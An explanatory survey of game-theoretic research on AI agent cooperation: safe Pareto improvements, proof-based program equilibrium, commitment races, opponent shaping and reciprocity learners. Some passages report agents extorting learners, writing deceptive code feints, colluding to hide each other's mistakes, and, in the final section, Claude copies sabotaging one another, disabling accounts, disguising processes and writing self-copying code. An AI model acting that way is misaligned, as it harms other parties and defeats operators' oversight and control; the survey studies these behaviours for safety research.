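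*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and both do badly if both dare. In this version, the second player can also concede, which gives it 0 and the first player 8. The second player always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede in ordinary play. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, which the players can share if they can pay each other.

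Before playing, the two players agree that each will write down "dare" or "swerve" and that these written choices will determine what they do. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", for instance, the second concedes and the first pays it 3 points, leaving the first with 5 points and the second with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

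| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps each player's incentives the same, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume the players will make the same choices as before. Neither player does worse in any row, and they don't need to agree on what is fair or who would have backed down.

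Reducing only the harm from a clash would be a mistake. Suppose both players choose at random, with odds such that neither could gain by changing its own odds. In the original game, each dares one time in six and averages about 2.67 points. If the payoff when both dare rises from −9 to −2 and nothing else changes, each dares two times in five and the average falls to 2.2. Under the agreement, each still dares one time in six, and the average rises to about 3.83.

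Payments don't help in ordinary Chicken, where the second player can't concede, because every outcome except mutual daring already gives the highest possible total, 6 points. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outside investor. If both players write "dare", they swerve instead but pay the investor 24 points between them, leaving each with the usual −9. The investor buys the right to this payment in advance, and the players split the price. With the odds above, the right is worth two-thirds of a point. The investor must have no way to influence the players' choices, since it profits when both write "dare".

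DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose another method, called renegotiation. Each agent keeps its original demands but adds a rule for replacing a wasteful clash with an outcome that is better for both. The rule takes effect if the other agent has a compatible one. For this to work, the agents must be able to check each other's programs.

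All of these methods need commitments that the other side can trust. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that the players can check afterwards by looking at what happened, such as a promise not to use a certain move. On the cluster, agents could use the operator's logs to check such promises.

The assumption that players will treat games with the same incentives in the same way is also questionable for language models, because their choices can depend on how a story is framed. Telling models to adopt a surrogate goal has worked poorly, which suggests that they won't reliably do so without extra help.

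Agents may also fail to adopt an available safe improvement. DiGiovanni (2026) warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems or their human overseers might first make commitments that rule it out. When several improvements are possible, the players may disagree about which to choose. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other. If the players can't agree, they have to play the original game.

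## Does it help if agents can read each other's code or bind themselves in advance?

The rules for repeated games respond to what another agent has already done, so the victim usually suffers a loss before it learns anything. The forecaster's agent might avoid that first loss if it could read the studio agent's code before lending it a machine.

Game theorists study this idea with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could score more by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004.

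The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 3 points each. A player that replaces its CliqueBot with a different program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, even though the game has no later rounds in which to punish a defector.

CliqueBot is safe because it never cooperates with a program that defects. But Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that it also defects against a program that follows the same rule in different code. If the forecaster and the studio each wrote their own version, their agents would never cooperate. The owners could add a list of approved programs, but then people would have to judge every program in advance. Having each program simulate the other doesn't work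 either, because the simulations would never finish.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues instead use programs that search for mathematical proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also be used to reason about programs.

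FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. It is harder to see what two FairBots will do, because each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. But Barasz and colleagues show, using a result by Vladimir Slepnev, that the two cooperate:

1. If there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, the first finds it and cooperates, and vice versa. Both facts follow from the code, so Peano arithmetic can prove them.
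2. Suppose there is a proof of the statement "both cooperate". Each FairBot then has a proof that the other cooperates, so both do cooperate. Peano arithmetic can prove this "if–then" claim too.
3. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if Peano arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
4. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

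This works even if the two FairBots use different programming languages. It also works if they search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

Barasz and colleagues think FairBot wastes points by cooperating with programs that would cooperate no matter what. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a constant defector. For the second proof, PrudentBot may also assume that Peano arithmetic contains no contradictions. It needs this assumption because a program like FairBot defects when no proof of cooperation exists, and a system with a contradiction could prove anything, even that a constant defector cooperates.

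| Program | Against an exact copy | Against the same rule in different code | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | CliqueBot exploits it | Both defect |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | PrudentBot exploits it | Both defect |

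FairBot and PrudentBot also cooperate with each other. To defend PrudentBot, Barasz and colleagues give the example of a person with a cold. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. If the person did care about the virus, they add, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. That defence fails if the payoffs include only an owner's profit. A cooperative agent shouldn't take machines from any agent that lends them freely, as PrudentBot would on the cluster, so FairBot is the better model for a cooperative agent.

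Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. All three programs in the table have this property. The game is a single simultaneous choice with no chance to retaliate later, so FairBot can't start a feud. FairBot still deters a self-interested player from defecting, because a defector earns 1 point against it and another FairBot earns 3. But being unexploitable doesn't protect against harm an opponent can do outside the game, and a spiteful opponent may be content for both players to get 1 point.

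The outcome depends heavily on whether agents require proof before cooperating or before defecting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) compares two programs that search for proofs up to a limited length. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, while its mirror image cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Löb's theorem leads two FairBots to cooperate, but it leads two copies of the mirror image to defect, even though their rule sounds friendlier. When the two programs meet, they must make opposite moves, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each into the other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the mirror image cooperates. An agent that trusts others until it has proof of hostility can therefore lose to one that demands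 proof of cooperation.

### What real agents lack

Real agents seldom have readable policies. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that mean nothing to another agent. Even with ordinary code, no general method can determine how every program will behave (Rice's theorem). FairBot handles this by defecting unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, so it also defects against some cooperative programs that it can't analyse.

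Lin and colleagues propose writing policies as code and having language models read them to estimate, rather than prove, what each program will do. In tests, a model repeatedly rewrote its own program in response to another player's code, and this worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. But players in these settings have less to gain from misleading each other than players in a prisoner's dilemma.

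Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well language models read such code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all 10 rounds with a program that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models, which are old by 2026 standards, were less accurate on programs that make random choices, such as generous tit for tat.

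Imperfect reading may be good enough against an opponent that isn't trying to deceive. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it judges that the other program will cooperate, and it recognises cooperative programs 88% of the time. In a single round with the standard payoffs, a cooperative program averages 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 points against it. A defecting program that passes as cooperative with probability m averages 1 + 4m, so defecting scores higher only if m is above 0.41. A 12% error rate is well below that, but a program designed to mislead the agent might pass as cooperative more often.

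Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. After each match, the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, others to deceive where it helped, and a third group only to maximise their score. According to another model that classified the programs, the deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses in their opponent's code, and only they made much use of feints (code written mainly to mislead). The cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures. They lost a few points to the other two groups.

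The researchers then simulated what would happen if successful types of agent multiplied. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive agents could form a stable population. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. Reading code therefore didn't reliably favour honest agents. The agents also relied on it less over time, and in the prisoner's dilemma they moved towards simple variants of tit for tat based on past moves.

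Agents also lack proof that the code they read is the code that will run. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. The studio could show the forecaster a FairBot and then run something else. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change their move without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the same game without code-reading. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

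Testing an agent without reading its code has a similar weakness, because the agent may behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter opportunism only if the agent can't tell them from real interactions.

Partial information can still support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program that received only an imperfect signal of which program they faced. In one version, a program cooperated if there was at least an 80% chance, given the signal, that its opponent was one it would choose to cooperate with. Every stable outcome was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 48%. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. However, a program that accepts less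 than certainty can be exploited, and a real opponent could write a new program to look trustworthy.

Finally, an opponent can misuse its access to an agent's code. FairBot loses nothing in the game by showing its code, but a more forgiving agent might, because the opponent can see how much harm it will tolerate. An opponent can also reward or punish any feature of the code it reads. Barasz and colleagues describe a "TrollBot" that cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with one that always defects. A program can win TrollBot's cooperation only by being exploitable, which is one reason no program does best against every opponent.

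The agents' owners may not always want them to cooperate. If a company uses one agent to check another's work, the two could cooperate by hiding each other's mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues treat such cooperation as collusion and suggest that designers control how much these agents can learn about one another.

### Binding oneself to retaliate

Submitting a program is a form of commitment, because the player can't change its response after seeing the other program. An agent could also commit to retaliation by installing a rule that it can't later change. The rule prevents the two sides from cancelling a punishment once it is due, even though both would usually gain by doing so. If the forecaster's agent has bound itself to close the link between the two firms for 30 nights after any cancelled job, the studio's agent can't persuade it to reopen the link early.

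The same rule also punishes accidents. Suppose each firm loses 2 points for every night without cooperation, the difference between 3 and 1, and the studio gains 2 points by cancelling a job. If the link closes for 30 nights, the studio loses 60 points (ignoring discounting), which is more than enough to deter it. But if a faulty clean-up rule also cancels a job about once in every 100 nights that the link is open, the link will be closed for 30 nights out of every 130, or 23% of the time, although neither firm wants a conflict. If the link closed for two nights instead, the studio would lose 4 points, still twice what it gains, and the link would be closed only 2% of the time.

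An agent that commits to retaliate should therefore choose the mildest response that deters and set an end date for it. It could also include an exception that reopens the link if the operator's logs show a fault. The studio's agent would then have a reason to disguise an attack as a fault, so the exception is only as reliable as the logs. Without an exception, the agent would retaliate even when the cause was a fault, like a small version of the Soviet "Dead Hand" system.

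### Races to commit first

Commitment can also help an agent that wants more than its share. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in itself if resisting would be worse. When two such agents meet, each gains by binding itself first. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

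The version of Chicken in the last section shows how much harm this can do. A player that dares alone gets 5 points and the other gets 1, while a crash gives each −9. Without commitments, the players average about 2.67 points each and crash 2.8% of the time.

Now suppose each player can first bind itself to dare, without knowing whether the other has done the same. A player that hasn't bound itself then sees whether the other has, and swerves if so. If neither has, they play as before. Let q be the probability that the other player binds itself. Binding itself earns a player an average of 5(1 − q) − 9q points, and waiting earns it q + 2.67(1 − q). The two are equal when q is about 0.19. If both players bind themselves with that probability, each averages about 2.35 points, and they crash about 5.4% of the time. The option to bind themselves leaves both worse off and nearly doubles the crash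 rate, yet neither player would gain by giving it up alone.

Kokotajlo stresses that an agent commits "first" if it does so before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. An agent can therefore lose by learning more about its opponent, which gives it a reason to commit while it still knows little.

In his main example, two advanced AI systems each bind themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, and the other draws the line at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. On the cluster, the studio's agent might have committed to punishing any demand for more than six of the 12 spare machines, and the forecaster's agent to punishing any refusal to give it eight, with each regarding its own punishment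 as self-defence.

One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may make them choose before they have thought enough. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that people can't easily bind themselves for life, while an AI system might do so by changing its own code. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet enough powerful agents to worry about their reputation.

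This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that AI systems behave this way. Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big. Researchers have only begun to test this on current systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions initial work on evaluating models' willingness to make commitments.

### Ways to avoid a race

A conditional commitment is less dangerous than an unconditional one because it depends on what the other side does. FairBot in effect commits to cooperating with anyone who provably cooperates with it, so two FairBots don't need to race to commit first. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study players who can credibly reveal how they would play by default and then commit to actions that depend on those defaults. Two agents that revealed incompatible demands could use such a commitment to replace the conflict with an outcome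 better for both. As with surrogate goals, the difficulty is making conflict less harmful without encouraging either side to demand more.

Conditional commitments don't help if they conflict. An agent committed to "I will accept six machines if you do" and one committed to "I will accept four if you take eight" could each reach agreement with some partners, but not with each other. Reading each other's code doesn't settle which division to choose either, because a version of the folk theorem applies to programs that can do this, and it allows many divisions to be equilibria.

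Kokotajlo notes that agents would all benefit from learning more before committing, but that each benefits from committing early. A shared waiting period could reduce the pressure to commit early. Each agent would announce its commitment but could withdraw it during a delay before it became binding. The two agents on the cluster would then discover, before their claims took effect, that they had claimed 14 machines between them. But each might hold out in the hope that the other would withdraw, so the waiting period would also need a rule for breaking a deadlock.

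Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a way for agents to revise commitments they made in ignorance. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning what situation it is in. For example, it might refuse to pay a blackmailer even when paying would now leave it better off, because a policy of refusing discourages blackmail. An "open-minded" updateless agent reconsiders its plan when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of, and works out what it would have committed to if it had known of that possibility at the start.

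Suppose the studio's agent had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when it decided that asking for more than six machines was bullying. If it were open-minded, it could reconsider after learning of this standard, without having to give in merely because the forecaster's agent had made a threat. But it would need to distinguish a real discovery from an argument its opponent had invented to weaken its commitment.

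Graded refusal can also remove the advantage of committing first. If the studio's agent applies it whether or not the forecaster's agent has bound itself, the forecaster's agent gains nothing by committing to eight machines. But this works only if the forecaster's agent takes the refusal policy into account. It could instead bind itself to ignore that policy and hope that the studio's agent will prefer four machines to none. Both sides have the same reason not to adapt, so theory alone can't determine which should give way.

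### One policy in many copies

A commitment by an AI system is believable only if all its copies keep it. If they follow one stable policy, an opponent that has checked one copy knows what to expect from the rest. Copies with different instructions, tools or memories may act differently, so the opponent has to check these as well as the model.

But every copy also repeats any error in the policy. Suppose a new version of the cluster's software reports routine clean-ups in a format that the forecaster's agent mistakes for an attack. If firms had built their agents independently, probably only some would misread the message. If they all use copies of the same agent, all of them may retaliate on the same night, and copies that belong to different firms may retaliate against each other. An attacker that discovers how to trigger the error in one copy can trigger it in all of them. Identical agents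 also don't always cooperate with each other, and in tests by the AI company Anthropic they have defected together.

A shared policy is also easier to repair, because one correction can fix every copy. But the owner can't make that correction if the agent has bound itself to a policy that nobody can change. A safer commitment would prevent the agent from changing its policy during a dispute, while letting the owner correct it through a procedure that other agents can see.

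## Can agents learn to defend themselves and still cooperate?

Someone who writes a rule like tit for tat has to decide in advance what counts as defection. That is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two moves. On the cluster, agents can lend machines, cancel jobs, fill queues and change permissions in so many combinations that no designer could list all the harmful ones. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let agents learn when to cooperate and when to resist. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward, though ordinary reinforcement learners usually learn to defect.

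### Why ordinary learners end up defecting

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simple agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent scored −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 0 and the other scored −3. Each agent learned how often to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. By the end of training, the agents averaged −1.98 points per round, close to the −2 they would have scored if both had always defected.

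Suppose both agents start by cooperating half the time, regardless of earlier moves. Against such a partner, always cooperating averages −2 and always defecting averages −1. The partner doesn't yet punish defection, because its moves don't depend on what the agent does. Both agents therefore defect more often, and both end up with −2.

Defecting hurts an agent later, when its partner learns to defect too. Foerster and colleagues call these agents naive learners because each works out what it would gain as if the other never changed, and so doesn't connect its own defections with its partner's later behaviour.

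### Switching between two learned policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, got around this problem by training cooperation and defection separately. One of their tests was Coins, a game in which two players move around a small grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but when a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

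Their agent learns one policy that maximises the players' combined score and another that maximises only its own. It starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's moves, it simulates the rest of the game to estimate how much more the partner stands to gain from that move than from cooperating. When these gains add up to more than a set threshold, the agent defects for long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained. It then returns to cooperating, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

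In Coins, two of these switching agents scored 63 points each, compared with 68 for two constant cooperators and 2 for two defectors. Against a defector, the switching agent scored 16 points less than it would have by always defecting, while a constant cooperator scored 58 less. An ordinary learning agent came to cooperate with the switching agent but exploited the constant cooperator. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a version of the grim trigger, which treated every unexpected move as defection. It scored only 2 points against a copy of itself, because harmless differences in play made it defect.

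A constant defector can exploit the switching agent again each time the agent returns to cooperation. In the standard game from earlier sections, an agent might respond to a defection by defecting for k rounds and then cooperating again. Against a constant defector, it averages k/(k + 1) points per round and the defector averages (5 + k)/(k + 1). If k is 1, the defector gets 3, as much as it could get by cooperating. If k is 2, the defector gets 2.33 and the agent 0.67, the same as when the agent plays generous tit for tat. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making the punishment harsher each time, but that would also make repeated false alarms more harmful.

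### Steering how the other agent learns

Foerster and colleagues' own solution was opponent shaping, in which an agent steers how the other one learns. Their method, known as LOLA, looks for a change in policy that will raise the agent's score after the other agent has taken its next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected scores. LOLA changes θ₁ in proportion to

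∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

A naive learner uses only the first term, the direction in which its score rises fastest if the other's policy stays fixed. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in the other's policy would affect the first agent's score, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent's policy affects what the other learns, and η is the size of the other's learning step. An agent that returns cooperation gives the other a reason to learn to cooperate, so the second term favours reciprocity. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points and usually learned to play tit for tat.

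LOLA has to know or estimate the other agent's policy, and it assumes the other agent is a naive learner. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, an agent that doesn't need a model of its opponent. M-FOS treats each game as one move in a longer game, in which the opponent updates its policy between games. It goes through the opponent's training many times to learn which sequence of policies earns it the most reward overall.

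M-FOS averaged −0.51 points against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. It played tit for tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between defection and a policy close to extortion. The learner adjusted too slowly and did worse than if it had defected in every round. When Lu and colleagues gave the opponent time to find its best reply to each new policy, M-FOS learned a policy very close to Press and Dyson's extortion. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers hadn't expected this.

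Shaping can turn into extortion because a naive learner will learn to cooperate if cooperating earns it even slightly more reward than defecting, so the shaper can offer that small margin and keep the rest of the gains. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes a version of M-FOS that maximised both players' average reward and led every opponent tested to cooperate fully. But a victim can't choose the shaper's goals. People sometimes resist extortion by accepting a loss to make the extortioner worse off too, but the simpler learners that M-FOS extorted didn't.

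M-FOS needs many practice runs against fresh copies of its opponent. This could be realistic if companies sell their agents as products. The studio might rent a copy of the forecaster's agent and have its own agent practise against it before the two agents meet on the cluster.

Three newer methods try to produce cooperation without this kind of practice. A researcher could test how well the resulting agents defend themselves by pairing each with an opponent that defects at first and later starts to cooperate, then measuring how much the agent loses, whether it returns to cooperation, and how much harm it does along the way. The papers on these methods each cover only part of this test.

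### Rewarding an agent for returning influence

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, gave agents an extra reward for treating others as others had treated them. These agents, called Reciprocators, estimate how much the other agent's latest action raised or lowered their own expected reward, compared with what that agent does on average. They estimate their own influence on the other agent in the same way. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance, B:

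new B = old B + other's influence on it − its influence on the other.

Its extra reward for an action is

old B × its influence on the other.

Suppose the studio's agent cancels a job and lowers the forecaster's expected reward by 3, so B is −3. If the forecaster's agent is a Reciprocator, it gets an extra reward of (−3) × (−2) = 6 for an action that lowers the studio's reward by 2. An action that raises the studio's reward by 2 would reduce the Reciprocator's reward by 6. After the Reciprocator retaliates, B rises to −1, so the same retaliation would then earn it only 2.

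Retaliation therefore becomes less rewarding as the debt shrinks, much as a limit based on the injury suffered would require. But the reward doesn't cap the size of any one response. With B at −1, taking 5 points from the studio earns the agent more reward than taking 1. Taking 5 would leave B at +4, and the agent would then be rewarded for helping the studio, but only after the harm was done.

Zhou and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament among learning agents, with the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues. The table gives the average scores when each type of agent played a naive learner. M-FOS did slightly worse here than in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

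| Naive learner's partner | Partner's score | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator brought the learner close to full cooperation and shared the gains almost equally. M-FOS exploited the Reciprocator only slightly, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. In Coins, a naive learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to prefer coins of its own colour and still collected about as many coins overall. M-FOS held the learner back by reaching the coins first.

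Zhou and colleagues tested only opponents that were learning, not one that always defects. A Reciprocator measures influence against what the other agent usually does, so an opponent that always defects would soon appear to have no influence. The extra reward would then probably fade, leaving the Reciprocator to follow its ordinary reward and defect too. This would limit its losses, but it would no longer be trying to change the opponent's behaviour.

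The researchers saw Reciprocators return to cooperation after breaking it off themselves. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner came to cooperate so reliably that its influence almost disappeared. The Reciprocator's ordinary reward took over, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. This harm made its extra reward negative, which pushed it back towards cooperation, and the cycle repeated. Zhou and colleagues didn't add up the harm done in these cycles. The scores and coin counts show only the overall effect on each player.

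### Cooperation through mutual extortion

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate because they are able to extort each other. The researchers, most of them at Google, used small neural networks that adapt to the opponent during a game by reading its history. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the network itself. Training changes the network more slowly, over many games.

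Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other scored −1. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against fixed opponents with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. They had to work out from the moves alone which kind of opponent they faced. Under these conditions, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues identified the opponent to the agents at the start, or removed the fixed opponents, the agents ended up defecting.

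The researchers then studied the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed opponents. It learned to recognise an opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by taking advantage of how it adapted.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during games, and training reinforced the change until both cooperated.

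Two players using Press and Dyson's fixed extortion strategy cannot escape mutual defection. Weis and colleagues' agents can, because each also adapts to pressure from the other. Adapting exposes an agent to extortion, but it also lets two extortioners move each other towards cooperation.

With a more standard training method, the two extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they fell back into mutual defection.

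The experiments give some evidence that agents can learn to resist a constant defector. Agents found the best reply to several fixed strategies within a game, and the best reply to a constant defector is to defect. An agent with this ability should therefore lose points only while it works out what kind of opponent it faces. But the best reply to a constant cooperator is also to defect, and during mixed training the agents defected heavily against fixed opponents that didn't play like tit for tat. Such an agent cooperates with opponents that can retaliate and exploits those that can't, so it isn't cooperative in the sense of giving weight to others' interests.

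Weis and colleagues measured how cooperation grew between learning agents, but not whether an agent forgives a hostile opponent that reforms. They also didn't total the harm, though their scores give some idea of it. With the more standard training method, the extortioner in the second stage averaged about 1.25 points per round. The payoffs imply that its victim averaged at most 0.5, half of what the victim would have earned from mutual cooperation.

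Language models also learn in context, and Weis and colleagues think training them against varied opponents could produce cooperation in the same way. So far the evidence comes from small networks playing one game, and it doesn't show how language models behave without such training.

### Switching without seeing the other's rewards

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed an agent that sees only its own rewards. It learns to estimate the long-run value of each action and to predict how the other agent will respond. To guess how an action affects the other agent, it estimates what it would get itself if the two swapped places. It then learns two policies, based on these values:

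cooperative value = own value + α × value in the other's place

defecting value = own value − α × value in the other's place.

α is the weight on the other agent's payoff, as in Baumann's model, but the two policies can use different weights. The defecting policy is spiteful by design. Swapping places also requires the two agents to have the same actions and broadly similar incentives. For example, the forecaster's agent could misjudge the harm it does to the studio if a rendering job is much harder to restart than a forecast.

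The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much worse off the other agent's actions have left it than a cooperative partner's would have. Good behaviour reduces this total but can't take it below zero, so an opponent can't behave well in advance to offset a later attack. When the total passes a threshold, the agent follows its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and returns to cooperation.

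Morri and colleagues first left out the switching and paired a fixed cooperative agent with an ordinary learner in three repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In the stag hunt, players do best by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone does badly. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2.

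| Game | Fixed cooperator's score | Learner's score against it | Total for two ordinary learners | Total for switching agent and learner | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner exploited the fixed cooperator so much that the cooperator would have scored higher by always defecting. When the agent could switch policies, the same kind of learner came to cooperate almost always. The switching agent in the table learned both policies while playing. When Morri and colleagues trained the policies beforehand and froze them, the total in the traveler's dilemma rose to 19.3.

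The benefits were less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which two agents pick apples beside a river. Each apple is worth 1 point, but apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and cleaning it earns nothing. An agent can also "zap" a nearby agent, which puts it out of action for five rounds. Morri and colleagues counted the zaps their agents made over the whole of training:

| Pairing | Zaps attempted | Zaps that hit |
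|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents | 11,000 | 3,300 |
| Fixed cooperative agent against an ordinary learner | 31,000 | 6,000 |
| Switching agent against an ordinary learner | 60,000 | 12,000 |

The switching agent hit the learner about twice as often as the fixed cooperator did, although the counts varied widely between runs. The learner cleaned up more dirt when it faced the switching agent, but the two players' total reward was no higher. It averaged 16 with the switching agent, 18 with the fixed cooperator and 14 for two ordinary learners. These averages come from only five runs and their ranges overlap, so the differences may be due to chance.

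These counts are the most direct measure of harm in any of the three papers, but they don't separate retaliation from unprovoked attacks. The agent is designed to return to cooperation, and in the three simpler games it spent nearly all its time cooperating by the end of training. Morri and colleagues didn't test it against an opponent that always defects. Because the agent always returns to cooperating, such an opponent could exploit it again after every punishment, as with Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent.

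Much of the zapping probably comes from the spiteful defecting policy, which rewards the agent for harming the learner even when the agent gains nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent switches to a policy that pursues only its own score, so it would have less reason to zap. Morri and colleagues didn't try such a policy in CleanUp-Lite, so it isn't clear whether the learner would have cleaned as much with fewer attacks.

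## What do language-model agents do when another agent gets in their way?

Weis and colleagues expect that training language models against varied opponents could teach them to cooperate. Companies already deploy language models as agents, so researchers can also test how current models respond to interference.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test that resembles the dispute on the cluster. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines (simulated computers) and told each copy to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach. At the start, none of the copies knew the others existed. The researchers did 120 runs with each model, each lasting up to four hours.

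The agents' instructions conflicted because each had to replace the others' version with its own. Every model soon treated the interference as deliberate and began to sabotage the other agents while protecting its own work. The sabotage escalated. Agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that kept finding and stopping the others' processes. They hid their own programs under harmless names or disguised them as another agent's, and some of the malicious code copied itself.

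The researchers sorted the runs into four outcomes: force, if one agent locked the others out; passivity, if all but one gave up; truce, if all three agreed on a way to stop; and unresolved, if the run never settled. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or went unresolved, and the unresolved runs numbered in the dozens. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

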